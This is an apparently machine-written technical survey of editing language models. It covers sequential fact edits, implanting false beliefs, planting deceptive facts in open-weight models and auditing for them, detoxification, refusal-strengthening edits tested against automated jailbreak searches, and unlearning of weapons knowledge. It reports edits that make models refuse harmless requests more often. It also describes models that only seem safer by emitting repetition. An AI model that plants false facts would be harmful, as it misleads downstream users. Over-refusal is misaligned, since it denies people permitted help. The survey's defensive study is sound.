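*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* tested Llama 3.1 8B after about 1,000 sequential edits. With AlphaEdit, the model gave the new fact 60.4% of the time when it wrote its own answer, but correctly answered only 7.9% of the questions that required several facts. The paper's own method, GLIME, repeats earlier edits during training and adds preference tuning on unrelated prompts. It scored 83.0% and 18.4%, respectively.

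Part of the problem may be damage to the model rather than a badly stored fact. Removing the preference tuning from GLIME left direct answers almost as accurate, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the edited facts fell from 63.3% to 1.4%. The preference data was unrelated to those facts, so it probably helped by preserving the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

### Why long sequences of edits break a model

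Every edit slightly shifts the layer's output for other keys. If each shift has length ε and the shifts point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the total after n edits is about ε√n. If they all point the same way, the total is εn. After 10,000 edits, the total is about 100ε in the first case and 10,000ε in the second. The damage also compounds because each new edit starts from weights that earlier edits have distorted, while the statistics used to protect old facts still describe the original model.

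The normalisation in UltraEdit and RLEdit reduces the part that the shifts have in common. Subtracting the running average removes the gradients' shared direction, and dividing by their spread stops a few extreme gradients from dominating. Ma and colleagues prove that this keeps the updates bounded and makes unrelated ones nearly perpendicular, on the assumption that the gradients' average and spread drift more and more slowly. In their measurements on GPT-J, consecutive updates were indeed close to perpendicular. Their own method, StableEdit, starts with 2,000 warm-up edits to get reliable averages and also corrects for correlations between dimensions. These are the results on Llama 3 8B after 20,000 zsRE edits:

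| Method | New answer | Same, when rephrased | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36.8% | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1% | 81.2% | 26.3% |
| UltraEdit | 90.1% | 87.4% | 49.5% |
| StableEdit | 90.6% | 88.4% | 48.2% |

AlphaEdit's good result here is an exception. On Mistral 7B, AlphaEdit scored zero on all four datasets tested. Models edited using the methods with normalisation also kept their scores on five general language tests through 30,000 edits, so these methods largely solve collapse.

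The evidence that normalisation itself prevents the damage is weaker. When Ma and colleagues removed normalisation from StableEdit on Mistral 7B, success fell from 78.9% to 39.1%, the unedited model's score. It fell because the edits had become too small to have any effect, not because the model had collapsed.

These experiments are also open to the criticism of how researchers score edits, because they count matching tokens, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such metrics may not show whether an edit has really worked. The unrelated questions in the table show the locality problem again, since a measure of preservation should not rise from 39% to nearly 50%. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* retested two of the normalised methods on 1,000 facts with Llama 3 8B. UltraEdit's success fell from 89.9% under teacher forcing to 58.5% when the model wrote its own answers, and RLEdit's fell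 from 93.6% to 72.5%. In a multiple-choice test between the old answer and the new one, the unedited model chose the new answer 33.7% of the time, compared with 37.3% after UltraEdit, 41.9% after RLEdit and 79.4% after AlphaEdit, though AlphaEdit did more harm to unrelated abilities. The methods that withstand the most edits may do so partly because each edit changes so little.

### Which facts hold up under questioning

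*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard, under which a new fact should affect related tasks, survive challenges and look like ordinary knowledge inside the model. "Belief depth" is the paper's term for how far a fact meets this standard. It describes the model's behaviour and internal activity, and need not imply anything about a mind.

They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, they compared three methods:

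- the most effective of 20 system prompts that Claude had written to be as convincing as possible
- AlphaEdit, with the claim and its background broken into single-sentence edits
- synthetic-document fine-tuning, with 40,000 documents about the claim and 40,000 ordinary web pages, so that the model wouldn't bring the claim up everywhere

One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). To see how far the claim spread, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They then challenged the claim by telling the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false, asking it to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns.

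Beliefs implanted by prompting carried over to related tasks but did not last under pressure. AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often changing one part of a claim and leaving the rest. Only training on synthetic documents usually produced beliefs that passed both kinds of test, and even this method worked less well for the most absurd claims. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to check a text. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering made almost no difference to the implanted beliefs.

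The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which was designed for isolated facts, not several paragraphs of connected claims. The winning method also needs a lot of data, at 40,000 documents per claim. But if retrieval from its drug list isn't enough, a hospital that needs a corrected dose to show up in prescription plans has more reason to try the document method than a calculated edit.

### Edits planted to deceive

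People routinely download modified copies of open-weight models, and a copy with one false fact planted in it can look like any other. Yang and colleagues found only minor side effects from single edits, so such a copy would do as well as the original on standard benchmarks. Others might then fine-tune it, merge it with another model or build a product on it, and pass the false fact on to their users. Ma and colleagues warn that editing tools like theirs could insert false content or weaken safeguards, and they recommend access controls, audits and careful checks of edits.

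How much an auditor can find out depends mainly on what the auditor has:

| Check | Access needed | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| File fingerprint | The suspect file and the publisher's fingerprint | That something changed |
| Difference in weights | Original and suspect weights | Where the change is, its rank and sometimes its subject |
| Difference in outputs | Both models' next-token probabilities | Which questions the change affects |
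| Probe | The suspect model's activations, and labelled examples of implanted facts | Whether a particular statement looks implanted |
| Questions | Answers from the suspect model and a trusted source | Whether a particular fact is wrong |

### Finding and tracing an edit in the weights

If the original publisher lists a cryptographic fingerprint for each file, users can check a download in seconds and detect any change. This check doesn't help with a model that someone has openly fine-tuned, because fine-tuning always changes the fingerprint.

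An auditor who has the weights from before and after a change can subtract one set from the other, and the difference often shows which method was used. Full fine-tuning usually changes nearly every matrix. A merged low-rank adapter leaves a low-rank difference, often in many layers. ROME changes a single matrix, and the difference has rank 1. MEMIT changes several layers, and the rank of each difference is at most the number of edits. Rounding adds a little noise, so the auditor looks for a few singular values far larger than the rest. Later training can blur this pattern, and heavy quantisation might hide it.

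For a ROME edit, the difference also contains the identity of the subject. ROME's formula for Δ contains the factor (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where k is the subject's key and C describes how often keys point in each direction. Multiplying on the right by C cancels C⁻¹:

ΔC = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Every row of ΔC is a multiple of k. In the two-number example used earlier for ROME, C was diag(4, 1), the key k was (1, 1), and the edit added (0.4, 1.6) to the second row of W. The added row isn't a multiple of the key, but multiplying it by C gives (1.6, 1.6), which is 1.6 times the key.

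The auditor can estimate C from the original model and ordinary text, as the person who made the edit had to do. The auditor then runs a list of candidate names, such as every drug in the hospital's formulary, through the original model to find the one whose key is closest to the recovered direction. The match won't be perfect, because ROME averages the key over several contexts and the auditor's estimate of C will differ slightly. Once the auditor knows the subject, asking both models the same questions about it shows which fact changed.

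The calculation extends to MEMIT. After n edits in one batch, the rows of ΔC₀ are combinations of the n edited keys, so the auditor checks which candidate keys lie in the space they span. With 50 edits to Llama 3 8B, this space has at most 50 of the 14,336 dimensions of a key, and the key of an unrelated name is unlikely to lie almost entirely inside it. The test gets weaker as n grows and fails beyond 4,096 edits, because the matrix's 4,096 rows can no longer span all the keys.

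These methods rely on the editing formulas, so they work only for edits made with those formulas. Training on synthetic documents changes the weights by gradient descent over thousands of texts, which leaves no single key to recover. An auditor can see that someone trained the model but not which claims the documents contained.

### Finding an edit in the model's behaviour

An auditor who can also run the original model can look for edits made by any method by comparing the two models' outputs. Heavy editing is easy to notice this way. After the 2,000 MEMIT edits in Liu and colleagues' 2026 study, at the usual setting of λ, the most likely next token had changed on 23% of unrelated CounterFact prompts and 54% of the zsRE questions. A single planted fact is much harder to find, because it changes few answers besides its own. If the hospital relies on 10,000 facts and someone has altered one,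 an auditor who tests 500 of them at random has only a 5% chance of testing the altered one.

When the original model isn't available, the best way to protect important facts is to check all of them against a trusted source. Asking ten thousand short questions takes little computing. The auditor should ask each question in more than one way, because a shallow edit may not show up in some formats. In the true-or-false test on Qwen2.5, the model labeled 63% of the new statements false, even though it produced almost all the new facts when completing sentences. An audit that used only true-or-false questions would have missed many of those edits. Asking in several formats can also help the auditor spot facts that need further checking, because the model's answers about them conflict.

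Researchers have tried to detect implanted facts with probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on general knowledge and applied them to facts implanted through documents. The probes mostly classified the implanted false claims as true and the real facts as false.

A more demanding version did better. It used Llama 3.1 8B with 20 false facts and 20 true ones implanted, plus 20 facts that had not been implanted. A probe was trained on 59 of the 60 topics and tested on the remaining one, and this was repeated for each topic. The probe recognised most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the model's training cutoff, where the model had no knowledge to contradict them, and three of the five about earlier events. A deceiver would be most likely to choose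 plausible claims like these.

The probe needs access to the model's activations, known implanted facts to train on, and a suspect statement to test, so it can't search a model for unknown edits. It may also rely on the style of the documents as much as on their falsehood. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do, and the probe appeared to use a related signal.

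### Undoing an edit

A user who has the original weights can restore them, which removes the edit along with every other change made since. If the edit was the only change, subtracting its weight update Δ does the same. If the model had useful training after the edit, subtracting Δ keeps that training, but the result needs testing because the later training adapted to weights that included the edit. Corrections in an attached memory, such as GRACE's, are the easiest to undo because deleting an entry doesn't change the model's own weights.

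The hospital can prepare to undo its own edits. The sequential form of MEMIT calculates its total change to the weights, BA⁻¹, from two running sums, A and B. To withdraw one fact, the hospital subtracts that fact's kkᵀ from A and its rkᵀ from B, where r is the gap between the new value and the original one, and recalculates BA⁻¹. Within a single layer, this gives the weights the model would have had without that edit, apart from rounding. The hospital must store k and r for each edit, which together contain 18,432 numbers, or about 74 KB, for one layer of Llama 3 8B.

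Making a second edit on top of the first is less reliable. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* taught Llama 3 8B 1,000 facts, replaced them with contradictory ones, and then taught it the first set again. The table shows how often the model chose the answer it had most recently learned:

| Method | First edit | Contradictory edit | First edit again |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
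| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

None of the methods got back to its first score. The edits evidently have effects that a later edit doesn't remove. The experiment used one dataset and, for these figures, one model, but the result is a good reason for the hospital to withdraw a mistaken edit instead of making another on top of it.

A user with no access to the weights can override an edit by supplying the right information in the prompt. In the same study, adding a passage that supported the model's original answer reduced how often the model gave AlphaEdit's new answer from 79.4% to 5.9%. Retrieval from a trusted drug list could therefore override many planted doses, though an inaccurate document could override a legitimate correction just as easily. Facts implanted through synthetic documents would probably be harder to override, since the models in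 Slocum and colleagues' debates often argued back and cited details from the false story.

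## Editing behaviour instead of facts

Suppose the hospital's model sometimes insults an angry patient. The methods that could correct its drug dose are of little use here. ROME makes its change at a subject's name and aims for one particular answer. But a model can insult anyone in any sentence, so there is no single name at which to make the change, and many polite replies would be equally good. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, rule out ROME and MEMIT for this purpose because those methods target separate facts.

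Toxicity doesn't have one location in the model either. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues examined four models that DPO, the preference-tuning method, had made less toxic. Neurons linked to toxic output accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the improvement. The rest came from shifts spread across all the feed-forward neurons. Methods for editing behaviour therefore compare many examples with and without the behaviour, and change whatever differs inside the model between the two.

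### Removing toxic directions with ProFS

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, do this with a method called ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces). It starts from pairs of texts, one toxic and one not. The software runs every text through the model and records one activation vector per text at each layer to be edited. With the toxic texts' vectors as the rows of X⁺ and the others as the rows of X⁻, it calculates

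T₀ = X⁺ − X⁻

Much of what the two texts have in common cancels out. What remains still includes information about very common words, which the model needs. ProFS therefore averages the non-toxic vectors to get μ and removes the part of each difference that lies along μ:

T = T₀(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²)

Singular value decomposition then finds the directions that account for most of T. ProFS keeps the top k of them as the columns of a matrix V and changes the feed-forward block's second weight matrix, which writes to the residual stream:

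W → (I − VVᵀ)W

The new matrix writes everything except the part that lies along the chosen directions.

In a layer whose vectors have three numbers, with μ along the first, two pairs of texts might give the differences (2, 3, 1) and (−1, 3, −1). Removing the part along μ leaves (0, 3, 1) and (0, 3, −1), and the direction that accounts for most of both is (0, 1, 0). With k = 1, the edit removes only this direction, so a block that used to output (5, 4, 2) now outputs (5, 0, 2).

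Uppaal and colleagues checked what the directions meant in GPT-2 Medium by finding the vocabulary tokens closest to each. Those closest to μ were commas, "the" and "and". The top two directions matched mostly swear words, while the next two matched ordinary topics such as politics. Cross-validation, which compares settings on held-out data, also led them to k = 2 for this model. Skipping the step that removes μ lowered the toxicity score from 26.8% to 9.9%, but the model wrote nonsense and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, tripled.

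The edit covers only feed-forward blocks from a middle layer onwards. Attention blocks and earlier layers can still write along the toxic directions.

### The connection to DPO

The title's claim is that ProFS approximates one step of DPO with the noise removed. The argument uses a drastically simplified model in which a single matrix W connects an activation x to the next token. DPO's first update to W is then proportional to the average over all pairs of

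w_p x_pᵀ − w_r x_rᵀ

where x_p and x_r are the activations for the preferred and rejected texts, and w_p and w_r are the output vectors of the tokens that follow. This also contrasts the two activations, so it contains the toxic directions, but mixed with common-word information and random variation. DPO needs many pairs to average out the random part, whereas singular value decomposition picks out the dominant directions immediately.

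The derivation is loose. It cancels two normalising terms that are equal only if both tokens follow the same text, and real DPO takes many steps through a non-linear model. Measurements in GPT-2 give it some support. The toxic directions accounted for a much larger share of DPO's actual first update than of a random matrix, especially in later layers and with more pairs.

The argument also explains why wrong labels have little effect on ProFS. If someone swaps the labels of the second pair in the example, its difference becomes (0, −3, 1). The average of the two differences then changes from (0, 3, 0) to (0, 0, 1), which has no component in the toxic direction. But singular value decomposition depends on TᵀT, to which a row and its negative contribute the same amount, so it still returns the toxic direction, (0, 1, 0). On GPT-2 with half of 500 labels swapped, ProFS lowered the toxicity score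 from 48.0% to 28.2%, while DPO raised it to 51.4%.

This robustness also limits ProFS. The method doesn't distinguish the good side of a pair from the bad one, so it would make the same edit if every label were wrong. It can therefore remove a difference between two kinds of text, but it can't shift a model from producing one kind to producing the other.

In the version published in 2025, Uppaal and colleagues compared ProFS using 500 pairs with DPO using 2,000. They gave the models prompts known to provoke toxic text and had a classifier score the continuations.

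| Model | Toxicity: original | DPO | ProFS | Perplexity: original | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.0% | 36.4% | 26.8% | 29.7 | 29.9 | 32.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5% | 36.4% | 30.4% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 33.5% | 24.0% | 26.0% | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5% | 45.3% | 43.5% | 14.7 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3% | 43.7% | 37.4% | 13.2 | 14.0 | 14.5 |

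ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO on four of the five models, usually with slightly worse predictions of ordinary text. The exception was the only instruction-tuned model, which is also the most like the hospital's. With 50 pairs on GPT-2, ProFS reduced toxicity to 30.6%, while DPO barely changed it. With 500 pairs, ProFS took 16 seconds and DPO about three minutes. DPO ran with another group's default settings, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

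### Subtracting harmful behaviour

Another approach is to fine-tune a copy of the model to misbehave, then subtract the resulting change in weights, called a task vector, from the original model. Ilharco and colleagues did this to GPT-2 Large, using a copy trained on toxic comments. *Safety Arithmetic* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to chat models that already refused many harmful requests. It took the task vector from a copy fine-tuned on harmful answers, set all but the largest entries to zero, and subtracted a multiple of the result.

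The trimming was essential. Tests of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on five sets of harmful requests gave ten comparisons. Subtracting the whole vector made the models slightly less safe in nine of them, while subtracting the trimmed vector made them safer in all ten. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Mistral's rate of unsafe answers rose from 61% to 63% with the whole vector subtracted and fell to 40% with the trimmed one. One plausible reason is that the small entries mostly reflect incidental effects of the fine-tuning.

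Hazra and colleagues got their best results by also steering the model's activations towards safe answers, which lowered Mistral's rate to 24%. This combination isn't purely a weight edit, because the steering has to run with the model. One of the five test sets had also supplied the harmful answers for the fine-tuning, so the results on that set are weak evidence of how the method handles new requests.

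### Strengthening the parts that recognise harm and refuse

An edit can also amplify a behaviour that the model already has. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, looked for the components that make a model refuse, using 51 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as how to make a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items. They found attention heads that attend more to the differing word when it is harmful. They then derived a refusal direction by comparing the model's internal activity while it refused and while it helped. Finally, they identified the later attention heads and feed-forward neurons that contribute most to that direction.

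Copying the detection heads' output from a harmful prompt into the run for its harmless counterpart closed 18% to 71% of the gap in how strongly the refusal heads acted on the two prompts, depending on the model. This is evidence that the detection and refusal heads work together.

To strengthen refusal, Chu and colleagues doubled the output weights of the top 3% of heads of each kind and, in some models, also multiplied the output weights of the top 1% of neurons by 1.5. They then attacked each edited model with a fresh automated search for a string of characters that would make it comply.

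| Model | Safe answers under attack: before | After | Borderline harmless prompts refused: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77% | 98% | 38.8% | 45.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 87% | 69.4% | 64.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 62% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| Guanaco 7B | 10% | 18% | 19.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30% | 70% | 18.8% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 53% | 89% | 26.1% | 35.9% |

These are large gains for an edit that needs no training. But over-refusal rose by 6 to 17 percentage points on five of the six models, more than the "marginal changes" the paper describes. Accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by about 2 points on average, though Qwen2.5 lost almost 8 points on a test of physical common sense.

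Strengthening more components could make the model less safe. Under a different attack, Llama 3 gave safe answers 89% of the time with both kinds of head strengthened, but only 27% when the neurons were strengthened too.

### Models that only seem safer

A model that only writes "Car. Car. Car." can pass a safety classifier because its output contains nothing harmful. Dong and colleagues call this pseudo-detoxification. They tested two editing methods on six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. DINM chooses which weights to change by comparing the model's internal responses to safe and unsafe text. FT-M fine-tunes the model on a safe answer to an attack prompt. Each edit targeted one harmful request, and they restored the original model before the next edit.

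At one fairly strong setting, DINM eliminated nearly all the unsafe answers to 50 requests, but Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B produced almost nothing but repetition. Only Qwen2 7B stayed safe without noticeable repetition, and FT-M made even that model repeat itself. Dong and colleagues then varied the learning rate and the number of editing steps. Stronger edits generally produced fewer unsafe answers and more repetition, while weak ones left many unsafe answers.

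They therefore count both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures. If an edited model gives 2 unsafe answers and 40 repetitive ones to 50 requests, the usual score is 96% safe, but the model has failed 42 times. They used this count to choose the settings for their later experiments. The count can still be too low, because the detector catches only extreme repetition and other kinds of nonsense can pass. It also doesn't cover over-refusal, since every request in the test is harmful.

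Even with settings chosen this way, edits didn't accumulate well. When Dong and colleagues made ten edits in a row without restoring the model, failures fell steadily only on Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2 7B got worse after the eighth edit. Edits made in English also rarely carried over to other languages.

They didn't test ProFS, whose published perplexity scores make a total collapse unlikely. But ProFS had the same problem without the step that removes μ. That version got the lowest toxicity score in the ProFS experiments, but its text was unreadable.

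### Weight edits compared with steering and prompts

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, compared ways to make a model safer without training it. They describe ProFS but exclude weight edits from their experiments, on the ground that these mainly target toxic language. The measurements do show what an edit has to compete with. These are some of the results for Mistral 7B:

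| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Chat quality (out of 10) | Academic knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 9% | 8.2 | 55.6% |
| Standard safety prompt | 90.0% | 23% | 7.8 | 52.1% |
| Prompt that puts safety first, with examples | 99.0% | 38% | 8.9 | 32.8% |
| Steering towards refusal | 75.0% | 19% | 5.6 | 55.6% |

Prompts made the model refuse harmful requests far more often than steering did, but the longer prompt badly disrupted its answers to multiple-choice questions. Steering didn't affect those answers, but it made the model much worse at conversation.

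Neither method slowed generation much. On Llama 2 7B, the longer prompt increased the input from 86 tokens to 896, but responses took slightly less time because they were shorter. Steering increased the average response time from 8.6 to 10.8 seconds, but the answers were also about a quarter longer, so the time per token hardly changed. A weight edit adds no computation when the model runs, because the software just loads different weights. This is a small advantage, since the other methods add so little time, and it matters more that nobody can remove the edit by changing the prompt.

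In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models resist orders to lie. They asked a model the same 25 questions with instructions to answer falsely and with instructions to answer truthfully, and compared how active each input to each weight matrix was. Each weight's score is its size multiplied by a contrast that is positive only if its input was at least 2.7 times as active under orders to lie as under orders to tell the truth. The edit takes the 4% of weights with the highest scores in each matrix and shrinks them, deletes them or reverses their sign, whichever works best on validation questions. A separate edit, built from 25 questions about gender, targets orders to give sexist answers.

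| Average over five models | Unedited | Prompt asking for good conduct | Steering | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers, first set of orders to lie | 63.0% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
| Honest answers, second set | 54.5% | 53.8% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Sexist answers when ordered to give them | 57.9% | 30.2% | 50.9% | 24.3% |

The edit had the best average in every row, though its lead over the best alternative in resisting orders to lie was within the margin of error on two of the five models. Combining the edit with a prompt worked better, reducing sexist answers to 11.9%. The edits against sexism lowered MMLU scores by 0.5 to 5.4 points. On four models, the edits against lying reduced compliance with legitimate requests for false statements by 8 to 29 points. For example, if a hospital asked the model to play a patient who hides a drinking problem, so that students could practise,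 the model might keep telling the truth.

The advantage was less consistent in longer conversations. In a separate experiment, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built each edit from prompts in one format and tested it in seven. In new formats with a single message, edited models answered honestly 95.8% of the time on average, against 83.4% with steering. In conversations of several turns, the results depended on the model:

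| Honest answers over several turns | Unedited | Steering | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 71.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 82.6% | 86.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.0% | 71.9% | 66.2% |
| Falcon3-3B | 58.4% | 52.0% | 51.3% |

On Phi and Falcon, the edited model was less honest than the unedited one. A lack of knowledge can't explain this, since all four unedited models answered truthfully at least 96.9% of the time in such conversations when told to. Steering changed activations in only one layer, while the edit changed weights in many, so the experiment doesn't show that editing weights is inherently better than steering activations.

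### When an edit can replace fine-tuning

An edit is a reasonable substitute for fine-tuning when the aim is to reduce a behaviour, or strengthen one the model already has, and pairs of examples can isolate that behaviour. Insulting patients is one such behaviour, so the hospital could try ProFS with 50 pairs in an afternoon and discard the result if it didn't work. Subtracting a direction can't teach the model what to do instead, so fine-tuning is better when the model has to learn, for example, how to answer a question about overdoses helpfully within limits.

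An edit can block the usual route to a behaviour but leave others open. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues suggest that their multi-turn results may be an example of this, and they found that the edit had no effect on lies a model tells because it has an incentive to. Fine-tuning can have the same weakness. *REPO*, a 2026 paper on detoxification, reports that after training with DPO and similar methods, simple probes still find harmful directions in a model's activations, and adversarial prompts or a little retraining can bring the toxic output back. Its own method trains the model to represent toxic continuations in the same way as harmless ones.

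An edit may have worked even if a probe can still find a direction for toxicity inside the model. The hospital's model has to recognise abuse to respond calmly to an abusive patient, so it should still represent toxicity internally. It is better evidence that the edit only hid a behaviour if the behaviour returns when the wording, language or length of the conversation changes. Before relying on an edit, the hospital should therefore test it in long conversations with angry patients and have someone read the answers.

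## Removing dangerous knowledge

An edit that only hides the model's habit of insulting patients may be good enough for the hospital, since the worst outcome is another insult. Knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon needs to be removed rather than hidden, especially from an open-weight model that anyone can retrain. Researchers call attempts to remove such knowledge "unlearning", but they also use the word for two other aims.

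### One word for three aims

Suppose a patient asks the hospital to delete their letters after it has fine-tuned its letter-writing model on them. The aim is to undo the influence of particular training data, and the hospital succeeds if the model behaves like one trained without those letters. Such a model may still describe the patient's illness correctly, because it learned about the illness from other letters. The hospital can meet this standard exactly by training a new adapter on the remaining letters for a few dollars, but a developer who wants to delete a few documents from a pretraining corpus can't afford to repeat the pretraining.

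Removing a body of knowledge means removing all the model's knowledge of a subject, whichever training documents it came from. Stopping a behaviour, such as insulting patients, is different because it may leave all the relevant knowledge in the model.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call the deletion of particular examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. Let D be the training data, S the examples that someone wants gone, and S_full all the examples in D that show the same concept. The ideal results are then

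untraining: a model trained on D without S

unlearning: a model trained on D without S_full

If S contains ten of a thousand articles on a subject, perfect untraining may leave the model's knowledge of the subject almost intact. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue for the opposite usage, in which "machine unlearning" means only the deletion of specified data and the rest is called suppression, editing or refusal. Their main concern is evidence. An order to forget bomb-making has no fixed boundary, since it might or might not cover general chemistry. And a model that fails a set of test questions need not resemble one that never saw the material. This second point matters more than the vocabulary, and it applies to most of the research on dangerous knowledge.

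### Measuring dangerous knowledge with harmless questions

The standard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) and built at a cost of more than $200,000. It has four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so guessing gives 25%. The public version has 3,668 questions, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so specialists wrote questions about neighbouring or preliminary knowledge and removed anything sensitive. They kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions private. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute.

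A high score doesn't make a model dangerous, because building a weapon takes much more than isolated facts. A low score is also hard to interpret. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option answers 46% of the biology questions correctly. A model that had never read any virology could therefore score well above chance (25%), and a score near chance after unlearning may mean that the model can no longer process such questions normally.

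### Gradient ascent and its repair

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. It raises the usual loss, −log p, on a "forget set" of unwanted text, which amounts to minimising

loss = average of log π(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the model's probability for the text y after the prompt x. This loss has no lower limit, since log π falls towards minus infinity as π approaches zero.

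Another problem is that gradient ascent pushes the model hardest on text it has already forgotten. In ordinary training, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so the push fades as the model learns. Gradient ascent applies the same push in reverse, so it grows as the model forgets. The factor 1 − p is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that under gradient ascent the model's other abilities quickly collapsed and its answers turned to gibberish.

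Negative preference optimization (NPO) is DPO with the preferred answer left out. It treats the unwanted text as a rejected answer and minimises

loss = −(2/β) log σ(−β log(π/π_ref))

where π_ref is the original model's probability for the same text. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, it is 0.67 when a passage is a thousand times less likely than at the start, and 0.02 when it is 10²⁰ times less likely. A 100-token passage becomes 10²⁰ times less likely when each token's probability falls, on average, to 0.63 times its starting value. In a simplified setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that the model's parameters move away from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under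 NPO.

They tested NPO on invented biographies of 200 authors, which they had first taught to Llama 2 7B. When they tried to delete 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining biographies gave answers statistically similar to those of a model retrained without the deleted biographies, while largely preserving other abilities. The comparison with a retrained model makes this a proper test of untraining, but it provides little evidence about removing hazardous knowledge, which is spread over many documents that nobody has listed.

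### Scrambling activations with RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes what happens inside the model instead of its output probabilities. Let h be the model's activation vector for a token at a chosen layer, and u a random direction. The method minimises

‖h − c·u‖² on hazardous text + α × ‖h − h_original‖² on ordinary text

The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless vector whose length is set by c, and the second keeps the activations for other text close to their original values. Only three layers need to change. Li and colleagues first published the method as CUT, a version that took its directions from the difference between prompts describing a novice and prompts describing an expert.

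CUT lowered Zephyr 7B's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%. Its score on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Within MMLU, the model kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the ones removed. Li and colleagues left the chemistry questions out of their unlearning experiments because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

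Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, show that harmless questions can suffer even when the average score looks healthy. They put a hazardous question before an ordinary MMLU question and scored only the answer to the ordinary one. These are the results for Zephyr 7B:

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MMLU after a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 55.9% |
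| Gradient ascent | 27.3% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 25.6% |
| RMU | 28.6% | 26.6% | 56.5% | 29.5% |
| RA² | 29.8% | 29.2% | 56.6% | 42.2% |

Gradient ascent removed all the model's other knowledge along with the dangerous knowledge. RMU preserved academic knowledge, but when the prompt mentioned the dangerous subject, the model did little better than guessing. The RMU model answered "chlorophyll" when asked which pigment makes plants green, but it produced nonsense when the question followed a preface that mentioned biosecurity. Staff on an infectious-disease ward would run into this problem constantly.

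Ling and colleagues' own method, RA², pulls the activations for hazardous text towards nearby activations for harmless text, so that later layers still receive usable input. This reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. On Qwen3 8B, RA² lowered the MMLU score by 6 points, while RMU lowered it by nearly 16.

### Removed or only hidden?

The first robustness tests were encouraging. After CUT, simple probes could recover the hazardous answers from the model's activations only slightly more often than chance. A seven-hour automated search found no jailbreak, though Li and colleagues tried it on only one prompt per subject. But scrambled activations would make a probe fail even if the knowledge were still in the weights, most of which had not changed.

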